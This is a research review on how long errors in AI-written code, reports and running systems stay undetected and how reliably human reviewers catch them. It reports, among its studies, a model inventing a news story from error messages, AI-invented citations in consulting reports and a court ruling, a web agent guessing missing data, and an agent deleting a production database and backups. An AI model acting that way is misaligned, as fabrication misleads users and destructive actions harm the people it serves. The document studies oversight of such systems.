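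Developers choose which agent gets which task, and Kraishan warns that the mix of tasks may explain part of the result, so it is not a reliable ranking of products. The projects differ too, since only 9,750 of the study's 33,596 agent pull requests come from the projects that supplied the human ones. The study also detects reverts crudely, by searching for revert messages among later commits to the file that the pull request changed most. Kraishan notes that this misses cases where a developer rewrites the code without a revert message. It could presumably also pick up a revert of some other change to the same file.

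### One dataset, 88 analyses

These results disagree about agent code. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) examined how much of the disagreement comes from how survival is measured. They tracked the lines added by 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 projects until the end of 2025, then ran 88 survival analyses on the same data, varying only choices that a careful researcher might make. They kept Devin separate from Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, which work under closer human supervision.

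For the supervised agents, the analysis choices hardly affected the direction of the result. Agent lines lasted significantly longer than human lines in 24 of 44 analyses and significantly less time in one, while the other 19 showed no clear difference. Most of this pattern came from Copilot. For Devin, the estimate was above 1 in some analyses and below 1 in others.

| Treatment of Devin's code | Hazard ratio against human code |
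|---|---|
| Each line counts once | 0.90 |
| Each line counts once, including third-party and generated files | 0.39 |
| Each line counts once, without Devin's largest pull request | 1.42 |
| Each line counts once, only pull requests with at least 8 months of follow-up | 1.70 |
| Each line counts once, compared only within the same project | 1.06 |
| Each pull request counts once | 1.19 |
| Each block of adjacent lines counts once | 1.56 |

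Much of the movement comes from a single pull request. It added 36,537 lines, which is 41.7% of everything Devin wrote in the dataset, and hardly anyone has changed them since. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), an earlier study of the same pull requests, illustrates the effect of one very large pull request with an invented example. One of 100 pull requests adds 10,000 lines, which someone soon reformats, while the other 99 add 10 lines each that nobody ever changes. As a result, 91% of the lines have changed, but only 1% of the pull requests have. In the real data, agent lines as a whole lasted longer than human ones when each pull request counted equally (0.83), but the difference was not significant when each line counted equally.

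The 0.39 figure is very low because some projects store copies of other people's libraries, or files that a program has generated, and replace those files entirely. In this dataset, 96% of the lines in such files came from human pull requests, which made human code look short-lived.

A study's results also depend on how it tracks lines of code. Some tools identify a line only by its number, so if somebody inserts a new line at the top of a file, every line below it appears to have changed. When one of the researchers checked a sample by hand, only about 36% of the changes reported by such a tool were real. For a tool that tracks lines through moves and file renames, the figure was about 99%.

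The result for Devin depended most on how Rahman and colleagues calculated the uncertainty. One commit that reformats a file can change a thousand lines at once, so those changes aren't independent evidence. When they treated all lines as independent, the confidence intervals were about 50 times too narrow, and 15 of the 22 analyses across projects found that Devin's code changed significantly sooner than human code. When they allowed for lines in the same project changing together, only 3 of the 22 found this, and randomly shuffling the labels for agent and human code often produced as many significant results. Comparisons within projects found no difference in any of 22 analyses, but only 31 projects contained both kinds of code, so these comparisons would probably have missed a difference smaller than threefold.

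The result on corrective changes also depends on how commits are classified. Rahman and colleagues re-ran Xia and Miller's design on their own data, as closely as the data allowed, and they too found no significant overall difference (0.92). For corrective changes, they got 0.68 when they classified commits mainly by keywords and 1.37 when they used language models. The first figure would mean that agent code needs fewer fixes and the second that it needs more, but neither is significant.

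The two methods can classify the same commit differently. A commit titled "fix: update PHP SDK code style to fix failing workflow" was the first to change 128 lines that Devin had written, and it changed only their style. The keyword rules classed it as corrective because of the word "fix", while two of the three language models classed it as an improvement to existing code. The count of bug fixes changes by 128 lines depending on this one label. The language models agreed with human labels about as well as two people agreed with each other, while the keyword rules agreed with them much less well.

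This does not refute Xia and Miller, whose classifier combined rules with a language model for unclear cases and agreed almost perfectly with a human in their own check of 100 commits. The 0.68 is therefore a poor guide to what their method would have found, and 1.37 is not far from their 1.49. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues got a similar result using verified fixes, which avoids the keyword problem. However, the agent that made the change also supplied 69.6% of the fixes, which weakens their finding. When Rahman and colleagues looked at 20 of Devin's changes to its own code, 14 belonged to the original piece of work, so some "fixes" may be the completion of an unfinished task.

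It seems more likely than not that agent code gets slightly more early bug fixes than human code, but it would not be very surprising if a study with better labels and more projects found no difference. After correcting for classification errors, Rahman and colleagues estimate that about one in four commits that change existing code fixes a defect, whether agents or people wrote that code. All of these studies also cover older AI systems. Xia and Miller stopped collecting data in May 2026 and Liu and colleagues in March 2026, while the studies of follow-up fixes and reverts, and the 88 analyses, use pull requests from before August 2025.

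*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81% of 300 engineering leaders told the debugging company Undo of an AI-linked production incident within six months. Without a matching figure for human-written code, vendor surveys like this one can't show whether that is a lot.

### How long do bugs last in ordinary software?

Bugs in human-written code can last a long time. The OSS-Fuzz study by Keller and colleagues found that they lasted a median of 324 days. The study appeared in 2023, so coding agents can have written little or none of the code. The crashes that a service like OSS-Fuzz triggers often come from memory errors, which attackers can sometimes exploit, so the figure applies to some security vulnerabilities as well as to ordinary bugs.

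The baseline is rough. It leaves out undiscovered bugs, which makes it too short. But uncertainty about when bugs were introduced can make it too long, as can bugs that predate their project's use of OSS-Fuzz.

Even so, at least half of those human bugs would still have been hidden after 30, 90 or 180 days. AI studies of that length would presumably miss slow errors in agent code too, so error rates measured early come out too low. The 42 days in Firecrawl and the three weeks in librealsense look short by comparison, but both errors stopped the program with a message as soon as the faulty line ran. Errors that give no such signal would probably take longer to find. There is no median for AI-written code to compare with the 324 days. In the data of Rahman and colleagues, fewer than half of the lines in any group had changed for any reason when observation ended.

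### What stops the clock

OSS-Fuzz records when it first finds a crash. The studies of AI-written code have no similar record of when an error was first noticed, so they measure the time until the code was changed or repaired.

The invented fee function, which divides by 365 even in leap years, shows how much these can differ. Suppose a team merges it in March 2026. In May a colleague replaces the bare number with a named constant, `DAYS_PER_YEAR = 365`. If a scanner had flagged the bare number, the warning now disappears, and Liu and colleagues would count the issue as resolved after two months. The same edit changes the division line, so a study that follows lines would record that the line's life ended, probably for a stylistic reason. Nobody fixes the error within 30 days of the merge or reverts the merge within 90, so the studies of follow-up fixes and reverts would count the merged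 code as sound.

The error is still in the code. A customer who adds up their 2028 bills may be the first person to notice it. The date of discovery would then be in an email to the billing department, not in the repository.

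## How long do errors last in documents, analyses and running systems?

Outside code repositories, most evidence about how long errors go unnoticed comes from written accounts, such as an engineer's incident review, a corrected edition of a report or a newspaper story. There are few of these accounts, but they often include details that repositories lack, such as who noticed the error and roughly when.

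### Twenty-two silent failures in one assistant

Wu's study of an AI assistant in continuous use is the most detailed of these accounts. The assistant started running in March 2026. It carries out about 40 scheduled jobs, such as sending its user an evening digest, and it uses language models from eight providers. Its defences include 4,286 unit tests, each covering a small piece of code, and 827 further checks on rules and settings. Over eight weeks, Wu wrote up 22 incidents in which something failed and no usable warning reached a person. Wu puts the silences at between 13 hours and 60 days, and the automatic checks showed no problem during most of them. (The range is not exact, since Wu also describes a nine-hour outage.)

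Wu sorts the incidents into five classes according to how they happened.

| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Quirks of the platform | A program that should have raised alarms stopped, and stayed off for seven days because nothing was monitoring it |
| Wrong design assumptions | A program identified the parts of a model's answer by their position, so when the model left out a line, every later part landed in the wrong place |
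| Swallowed or diluted errors | A digest failed for two days with the message "Bad Gateway", because three programs in a row had dropped the real cause, a used-up free quota |
| Fabrication | A model turned error messages into a news analysis |
| Missing steps and misleading diagnostic tools | The developers built, tested and registered a new daily job, but nobody added the line that would start it |

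Only one class of failure, fabrication, is specific to language models, and Wu describes four incidents of it. The largest class, missing steps and misleading tools, has eight incidents and the longest periods before anyone noticed a failure. One person developed the system with an AI collaborator, so AI may have written much of the faulty code, but Wu doesn't classify the incidents by whether the person or the AI wrote the code. The study is therefore better evidence of how long failures lasted in a system built around AI than of how long AI's own mistakes last.

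One of the swallowed errors closely resembles the undefined constant in librealsense. An automated tool added a line to eight scripts but not the import the line needed, so the line caused an error in each script. Unlike the librealsense script, these scripts caught the error and kept running, so all eight skipped a new validation step while every test passed.

In the 60-day case, a backup to an external disk kept failing because macOS denies scheduled programs full disk access by default. The failure had nothing to do with a model's output. Wu's team tested and rejected six explanations over several weeks. macOS was also blocking their diagnostic tools, and the empty results were recorded as normal. Wu elsewhere calls the same episode a 60-day investigation, so much of that time was probably spent tracing a failure somebody had already noticed, which would make the detection latency shorter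 than 60 days.

The study was also too short to capture failures that go unnoticed for a long time. It covered eight weeks of incident reports on a system that was only a few months old, so a failure that takes six months to notice could not have appeared in them.

### How an error message became a news story

A nightly job in Wu's system has a model extract interesting signals from about 290 notes, then has a model combine the signals into an analysis. Once, an invalid character in the collected text made a program stop halfway through writing its request to the model. The server rejected the incomplete request with an error message. A logging function printed that message to the same output channel as the job's results, so the next program stored it as a signal.

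The model at the last stage then received a batch of error messages and was told to find what connected them. It wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the assistant sent this to its user as a routine digest. The developers later added several safeguards, but Wu considers the most important fix to be a single redirection symbol that sends diagnostic messages to a separate channel.

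Testing each program separately would not have revealed the problem, because each did what its designers intended. The invented story was also harder for readers to spot than a crash, which would have left a gap in the digest.

Software that doesn't use a language model can also produce errors that go unnoticed. In one weekly review job, a simple fallback program ran when the model failed to respond. It sent leftover headings in place of the review and recorded that a model had written them. The output passed casual inspection for weeks.

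### Who noticed, and what the audit missed

Wu estimates that about 70% of the silent failures were found because a person reading the assistant's output noticed something odd, such as a shallow digest or the absence of the previous day's analysis. Unit tests found practically none, mostly because of how Wu chose the incidents, since a failure that a test catches straight away never becomes a silent one. The person reading the output was the system's own operator, who knew what it should look like and eventually set aside half an hour a week to examine it as a user would. An ordinary customer would probably notice less.

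For months, some of the automatic checks passed without checking anything. The program that ran them looked for each check's code in one field of a settings file, but 67 checks had their code in a field with a different name. For those checks, the program ran an empty piece of code, got no error and recorded a pass. The developers discovered the problem when they tested a new check by breaking the rule it was meant to enforce, and the check still passed.

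Partway through the study, Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the audit, as it stood before each one, could have caught it. The audit would have fully prevented none of them and given partial warning of two. In 12 of the 15, it had no category for the kind of failure involved. Wu also judged that the checks added after each incident would go at least halfway toward blocking a repeat for 13 of the 15.

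Both scores are partly a result of the method. The collection includes only incidents that the existing checks missed, so a prevention score near zero is almost guaranteed, and anything the audit did prevent is not among the 15. The score of 13 is inflated because the developers already knew about the incidents when they wrote the new checks.

Mistakes could recur when nobody had automated the lesson from an earlier repair. The developers had repaired the missing import in one script two days before the same mistake was found in eight scripts. Once they had turned a lesson into an automatic scan of the whole code base, Wu recorded no recurrence, but a few weeks is a short time in which to look for one.

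Wu concludes that how long a fault went undetected depended on how far it was from anyone or anything that could observe it, not on how complicated the code was. The examples fit this idea, but the evidence is thin. The system's human operator and the AI collaborator investigated and classified the failures, the AI also helped write the paper, and no independent person checked the classification. Wu doesn't claim that the frequencies would be similar in other systems.

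### Two reports, a ruling and a reading list

Few public cases outside software have both an approximate date of acceptance and an acknowledgement that someone used AI. These four do.

| Work | Accepted | Error made public | Delay | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte's review of a welfare system, Australia | July 2025 | August 2025 | Under two months | A university researcher |
| Deloitte's health workforce plan, Newfoundland and Labrador | May 2025 | November 2025 | About six months | Journalists |
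| A federal court ruling, New Jersey | 30 June 2025 | 22 July 2025 | About three weeks | The defendant's lawyers |
| A summer reading list in the *Chicago Sun-Times* | 18 May 2025 | 20 May 2025 | Two days | Readers |

The Australian review examined a computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss appointments or other obligations. The government department that had ordered the review accepted and published it. Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, then noticed that it cited a nonexistent book attributed to a law professor at his university. The review also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte disclosed in the corrected version that it had used a tool based on GPT-4o, and agreed to repay part of its fee.

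The Canadian plan addressed a shortage of nurses and doctors. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes several fake studies that the plan cited under the names of real researchers. Deloitte denied that AI had written the plan but acknowledged using AI for a small number of citations. The Independent, a local news outlet, had found the errors. Nine months later its reporter was still following the story, and *Watchdog says it can't investigate Deloitte over use of AI* (Brake, 2026) reported that the provincial government had drafted its response to the investigation with Deloitte's help.

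In New Jersey, Judge Julien Neals withdrew a ruling after the defendant's lawyers pointed out false quotations and misdescribed precedents. He later disclosed that an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research. In another case, a newspaper published a reading list that recommended 15 books, ten of which did not exist. A freelance writer had produced the list with AI for a supplement that the newspaper bought from another company, and nobody in the newsroom had reviewed it.

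It is hard to tell which checks these documents passed. The newspaper barely checked the reading list. The clients accepted the Deloitte reports but may not have looked up the references. The delays are also upper limits on how long detection took, because a reader may have noticed an error some time before making it public.

Errors were found soonest where many people used the document or had a reason to check it. Newspaper readers look for the books on a reading list, and lawyers look up the precedents in a ruling that went against their client. Fewer people follow the references in a long workforce plan. Four cases are too few to establish this pattern, but it is consistent with Wu's idea about distance from an observer.

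All four cases involve invented sources or quotations, which are unusually easy to prove wrong. A short search can show that a book does not exist. If an AI system had picked the wrong column of a spreadsheet, someone would have had to repeat the calculation to find out. These delays may therefore be a poor guide to how long errors in the analysis itself go unnoticed.

Two other cases are less certain because the use of AI is not established. *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a report on universities in Western Australia that had wrong sums and fake references, but AI's role in it is disputed. The consulting firm KPMG released a report on AI agents in October 2025 and later withdrew it. According to *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations* (Sherman, 2026), GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, had found invented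 and garbled citations in it. The findings reached the press in June 2026, about eight months after the report's release. Invented citations strongly suggest AI use but are weaker evidence than an admission.

For AI-drafted medical records and AI-written server or network settings, there seems to be no public case in which an error is confirmed to be the AI's and the time until its discovery is known. Experiments with clinicians who review AI drafts measure what they miss during the review, but not how long a missed error then stays in a patient's file. The well-known accidents in running systems tend to be obvious rather than hidden. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) recounts how an AI agent deleted a start-up's production database and its backups in nine seconds.

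### A Microsoft fault that lay dormant from July to November

For comparison, a fault in a large running system at Microsoft took months to appear. In July 2026, the company installed a Windows fix on the gateway servers that connect users to its email service, Exchange Online, and to other Microsoft 365 services. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), which explains Microsoft's preliminary report, says the fix ran without trouble for more than three months. On 12 November the servers began to lock up, and many customers lost access to their email for most of a day.

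The flaw caused lock contention, in which parts of a program delay each other because they need the same resource. The problem is worse on servers with more processor cores, because more work competes for the resource at once. Microsoft had tested the fix under load before releasing it, but those tests focused on weaker machines with fewer cores, according to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026). The tests of the invented fee function had a similar gap, because they included no leap-year dates.

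Microsoft's final *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists three conditions that together triggered the fault: reduced capacity because of planned maintenance, a shift of traffic from Teams (its chat and meeting service) to the Exchange gateways, and the North American peak in demand. Microsoft considers this combination within the normal operating range. The preliminary report had instead attributed the reduced capacity to an unrelated fault the day before, which had taken out nearly 14% of capacity. When servers locked up, the system moved their traffic to healthy ones, which then locked up too. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding.

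The fault was in use for between 104 and 134 days before the outage, depending on which day in July it began. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, a summary of the final report, puts the start of the outage at 16:20 UTC and the end of its impact at 16:10 the next day. Engineers began installing the repair at 7:20 that morning, so tracing the fault and preparing the repair took at most 15 hours. The fault's latency was therefore over a hundred times as long as the outage, slightly above the range of ten to a hundred that Wu gives for the AI assistant.

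The long delay before discovery also slowed the recovery. Companies usually release a change in stages or behind a switch so they can reverse it if something goes wrong. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive whom Constantin quotes, said these methods could not quickly undo a change several months old. The engineers had to write a new update to restore the earlier behaviour.

In a statement on 13 November, quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365*, Microsoft called the outage "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI / agents". In this early account, Microsoft blamed a previous network capacity upgrade, whereas later reports blame the Windows fix. Microsoft also didn't say in the statement whether a programmer had used an AI assistant to write the fix.

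Woodruff treats the fault as an example of an error in carefully reviewed, human-written code. This is a reasonable reading of Microsoft's statement, and Woodruff has no obvious motive to protect AI, since the essay argues that developers now produce AI-written code faster than they can review it. Woodruff also concedes that nobody can point to an outage that AI-written code caused. When the *Financial Times* linked outages at Amazon's shops in March 2026 to AI-assisted changes, Amazon replied that AI-written code had caused none of them.

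That concession is hard to reconcile with the Undo survey, in which most engineering leaders reported an AI-linked incident. The two may use different definitions of "linked", and companies may admit in an anonymous survey what they would not publish under their own name. If Woodruff's reading is right, the Microsoft case shows that ordinary software faults can stay hidden for months at a company with extensive testing, but it does not show whether AI-written faults last longer.

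### Why cases don't give a typical latency

A single well-documented case can show that an error got past certain checks and how long it stayed hidden. It can also show how this happened, as Wu's account of the invented platform crisis does. But one case can't establish how long errors typically stay hidden, because that depends on all errors, including those that nobody has found or written about.

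Suppose an organisation accepts 100 faulty reports on the same day. Readers find 50 of the errors after one month and the other 50 after three years. Somebody who collects cases at the end of the first year will have only the first 50, with an average latency of one month. The true average is 18.5 months. Collecting cases from more organisations in the same way would not correct the estimate, because the errors that take longer to find would be missing there too.

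Selection can also make latencies look too long, as with Wu's choice of incidents. A journalist is more likely to write about a government plan that was wrong for six months than about a memo that a colleague corrected the same afternoon. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collected five cases in which AI errors embarrassed governments, which is not a representative sample. Because selection works in both directions, the average latency of the published cases could be shorter or longer than the true average.

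The same problem affects the evidence on who finds these errors. People outside the organisation found all four errors in the table of documents, but errors found inside it can go unreported. An employee who discovers an invented reference in last month's report, for example, can replace the file without telling anyone. The table is therefore not good evidence that internal checks are useless after acceptance.

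## How reliably do people catch these errors at review?

Researchers can measure what share of errors reviewers catch by planting known errors in AI-generated work, asking people to check it, and counting how many they miss. Published cases can't show this share, because nobody knows how many errors the reviewers faced.

### Misses and false alarms

A reviewer can accept wrong work or reject correct work. The miss rate, m, is the share of wrong items that the reviewer accepts, and the false-alarm rate, f, is the share of correct items that the reviewer rejects. If w is the share of items that are wrong before review, the reviewer accepts wm of all items wrongly and (1 − w)(1 − f) rightly. The share of accepted work that is wrong is therefore

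wm / (wm + (1 − w)(1 − f))

The hypothetical team's 5% could come from w = 10%, m = 50% and f = 0. Of 1,000 proposed changes, 100 are wrong, and the reviewers accept 50 of those along with all 900 correct ones, so about 5.3% of the accepted changes are wrong. If the agents repair the 50 rejected changes and the team then accepts those too, the share is exactly 5%. Rejecting more work does not by itself lower the share of accepted changes that are wrong. If the reviewers also rejected a fifth of the correct changes, they would accept 50 wrong ones and 720 correct ones, which is 6.5% wrong.

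Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, distinguishes two reasons a reviewer might miss an error. In the theory, each item arouses some degree of suspicion, and the reviewer rejects every item above a threshold. Wrong items arouse more suspicion on average, but some correct items arouse more than some wrong ones. A reviewer may miss an error because the wrong item looks just like a correct one, or because the threshold is so high that even a fairly suspicious item gets through.

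The theory has a measure for each:

sensitivity: d′ = z(1 − m) − z(f)

threshold: c = −½ [z(1 − m) + z(f)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) = 0 and z(10%) = −1.28. A reviewer who misses half of the wrong items (m = 50%) and rejects a tenth of the correct ones (f = 10%) has a sensitivity of 1.28 and a threshold of 0.64, which means they lean towards accepting items. With the same sensitivity and a neutral threshold of 0, this reviewer would miss fewer wrong items (26%) but reject more correct ones (also 26%). Lowering both rates requires more knowledge, more time or better evidence.

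### Doctors checking drafted messages

Biro and colleagues tested 20 primary-care doctors from the Baltimore-Washington area in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. Each doctor received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies they could edit before sending. Four drafts contained an error. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists a misspelled drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, missed signs of a blood clot, and a reply that mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

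In a study of 20 doctors, each missed an average of two-thirds of the four faulty drafts, according to PcMed Project's summary, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Only one doctor dealt with all four, and only five flagged the ketoacidosis. At least 65% missed each error, but only 35% to 45% sent the faulty draft unedited, so at least a fifth must have edited the message without correcting the error.

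Afterwards, 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy. Every doctor worked from AI drafts, so the experiment can't show how many mistakes they would have made writing the replies themselves.

The evidence for clinical notes is weaker. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI systems that write up medical consultations, cites a vendor's comparison in which unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes and the vendor's automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. If the automated reviewer was right every time, the clinicians caught about a quarter of the faulty notes. But some of the reviewer's findings may be false alarms, and the vendor has an interest in the result.

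### Programmers working with a coding agent

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic Python skills built small functions with a coding agent whose output the researchers controlled. Each participant got two correct functions, two with a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and two with a silent defect that the checks missed. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent before handing it over.

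They handed over 43 of the 71 silent defects (61%) unresolved. In one task, the function had to keep a running total of a member's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor a sensible test with a cancelled charge exposed this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed it, because the total should then be zero.

The researchers traced how far each participant got with each silent defect:

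| How far the participant got | Number of defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks, or added general ones such as rerunning the example | 29 |
| Tested a particular requirement, but not the faulty one | 5 |
| Produced output that showed the defect, but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but did not manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Participants did something beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 cases, so few of the misses can be explained by a lack of effort. Most often, they stopped before they had any evidence relevant to the defect. In 34 of the 43 unresolved cases, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. A team that rechecked only the work its reviewers felt unsure about would have found few of these defects.

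The 61% depends heavily on the choice of defects. Participants resolved 75% of the defects in the refund task and 8% in another, a difference the researchers had not anticipated during their pilot runs. The tasks were also short, and one participant admitted to putting in less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes.

### Supervising an agent that browses the web

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied employees of a large technology company who used a web-browsing agent. One task, a small data analysis, was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Of 12 completed attempts, 10 ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price, so it estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed the estimate, but none of the three arrived at the right figure.

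In a second study, 12 employees judged finished answers with the help of one of three summaries.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% |
| Text with links to the evidence | 52% | 83% |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% |

Participants caught more wrong answers with the linked text than with the flowchart, but their sensitivity was practically the same (about 1.0 against 1.1). Their threshold for rejecting an answer dropped from about 0.8 to 0.5, so the links seem to have made them readier to reject answers without making them better at telling right from wrong. With the checklist they did better on both counts. These figures only illustrate the method, because each summary came with different questions, with two wrong answers and one right one. Participants could also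 reply that they had insufficient information, so the percentages are not exact miss and false-alarm rates.

People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. In a third study, the researchers built a new interface around the checklist. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right.

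### Unable to see it, or too ready to accept it?

An experiment can distinguish people who can't see the right answer from people who accept wrong advice too readily if it also tests people without AI advice. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified images by their proportions of dark and light cells, and a simulated AI gave wrong advice on one type of image. Participants without the AI misclassified 4% of those images. With its advice they misclassified 35%, or 32% if they had read a warning that it could make errors. People could classify nearly all of these images correctly on their own, so most of the errors made with the AI came from accepting its advice too readily.

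Code is harder to judge than coloured cells, and there both causes are probably at work. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, 16 participants caught one silent defect and missed the other. They rated themselves as more thorough on the one they caught, by 0.93 points out of 5 on average, which points to effort. But beginners resolved only 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, which points to ability. (Experience with AI agents, as opposed to Python, made no apparent difference.)

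The distinction matters for remedies because a warning can only lower the threshold. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed studies of how people respond to wrong AI answers and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising, perhaps because they also tell people where to look. Blanchard and colleagues add that most of these studies record whether people relied on a wrong answer. Few measure whether anyone grew suspicious or checked it, so we can often only guess why people missed an error.

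### Do people miss more as AI improves?

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is known as the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated it in *Nature* in 2005 by having people search cluttered images for tools. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If the same holds for review, reviewers will miss a larger share of errors as AI systems improve and make fewer of them.

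Vigilance also declines over time. Norman Mackworth reported in 1948 that people watching a clock-like pointer for occasional double jumps missed more of them after the first half hour. This predicts that reviewers will miss more errors in longer sessions, whether or not the AI has improved.

Complacency means monitoring automation less closely when it seems reliable. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people flew a simulated aircraft while an automatic system monitored the engines. They missed far more of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it kept changing. The difference disappeared when monitoring the engines was their only task.

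The closest modern parallel to these experiments is *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, in which a mock machine-learning model drew boxes around letters that people were searching for. As the boxes became more accurate, participants did better overall but also became more likely to accept a box around the wrong letter. That task was still visual search, and a direct test for language models would vary how often the model is wrong and measure the miss rate at each level. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) gave 577 people a diagram-making AI with an error rate of 10%, 30% or 50%. People who saw more errors used the AI less, but the study didn't measure how many errors they caught. Biro and colleagues suggested that a decline in vigilance might explain the doctors' misses, but all of their doctors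 saw the same four errors in 18 drafts, so the error rate never varied. The three findings are therefore plausible for AI-written text and code, but nobody has yet reproduced them there directly.

Economists make a similar prediction based on incentives. In Dell'Acqua's formal model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, people have less reason to make an effort as the AI they work with gets more accurate. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon conclude that the pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant rises sharply as errors become rarer, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.

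Even if reviewers get worse at catching errors, the accepted work may still get better. In the tool search, the miss rate rose about fourfold while the tools became fifty times rarer, so the total number of misses fell. Suppose the share of the hypothetical team's proposals that are wrong halves from 10% to 5%. If the reviewers missed 50% of errors at first, they would now have to miss all of them to let through as many as before. The number let through could rise more easily if the reviewers started out better. If they missed 20% at first and 50% later, they would accept 25 wrong changes per 1,000 proposals, up from 20.

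### What happens to real reviewers over time

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from coding agents over about seven months in 2025, for a total of 11,429 reviews. They put each person's reviews in chronological order and divided them into tenths. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last. Many of the other reviews only left a comment. Comments on specific lines fell by 22%, from an average of 1.01 per review to 0.79. Reviewers whose approval rate rose most also tended to cut their comments most.

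Over the same months, approval of human pull requests in the same projects fell, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient across the board. The agents' pull requests stayed about the same size. Yu and colleagues conclude that habit is the most likely explanation, but they concede that they had no measure of code quality. The agents received updates during 2025, and if their code improved, careful reviewers would also have approved more and commented less.

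The median time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This fits either interpretation, since it probably reflects a longer queue rather than slower reading. Comments are also a coarse measure of attention. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a further analysis of the same dataset, puts the median comment length at 11 words, and a reviewer can read a change closely and find nothing to say. The study establishes that behaviour changed, but not that the miss rate did, because nobody knows which of the approved changes were wrong.

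### A miss that nobody reports back

When a reviewer accepts a wrong change, the work usually goes ahead and nobody complains, just as when the change is correct. Until someone recognises the error, the reviewer has no particular reason to drop the habit that let it through. In the hypothetical team, the average defect stays hidden for six months, during which the team accepts another 6,000 changes.

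An experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues gives some direct evidence for part of this argument. Halfway through, participants saw how their first three solutions had really performed. They resolved 28% of the silent defects before that and 51% afterwards. They were no more likely to make extra checks in the second half, but more of the checks were about a specific requirement, and participants interpreted the results better. One said that failing a task they thought they had passed made them suspect "a trap in the questions".

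Every participant received this feedback, however, so practice could explain some of the improvement. Their confidence on silent-defect tasks fell only from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5. The feedback also arrived within the session, when they could still remember what they had and hadn't checked.

The rest is inference. Reviewers plausibly get worse without outcome feedback, but they might also stay as they were. News of an error plausibly helps less after six months than after ten minutes, since the reviewer may have forgotten the change. An experiment could test the effect of delay by giving some reviewers their results at once and others weeks later, and comparing their miss rates.

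The effect of even prompt feedback may wear off quickly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If it holds up, occasionally learning of an error late would do little to help a reviewer who spends most of the week approving work that looks fine.

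### When people catch most errors

People catch errors much more reliably when they know one exists. In Dissanayake and colleagues' tests, programmers missed most silent defects but readily identified faulty code when a failed check exposed it. Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, planted bugs in the AI-generated code given to 917 introductory programming students. Whenever the AI produced a correct solution, the platform tried to replace it with a slightly wrong one, such as one with a sorting loop that started at the wrong position. Students could therefore rarely finish a task just by rewording their request, and had to correct the code themselves.

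The students had read a warning that the AI was likely to make mistakes, and the platform showed them a failing test, so they already knew there was an error and only had to find and fix it. They did this more easily with the planted bugs than with failures caused by their own unclear instructions, probably because the planted bugs were small departures from a working program. People who often fail to notice an error may still be able to trace and fix it once it is pointed out.

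Expertise helps even without such a signal, but experts still miss errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The participants in the message experiment were also all practising physicians.

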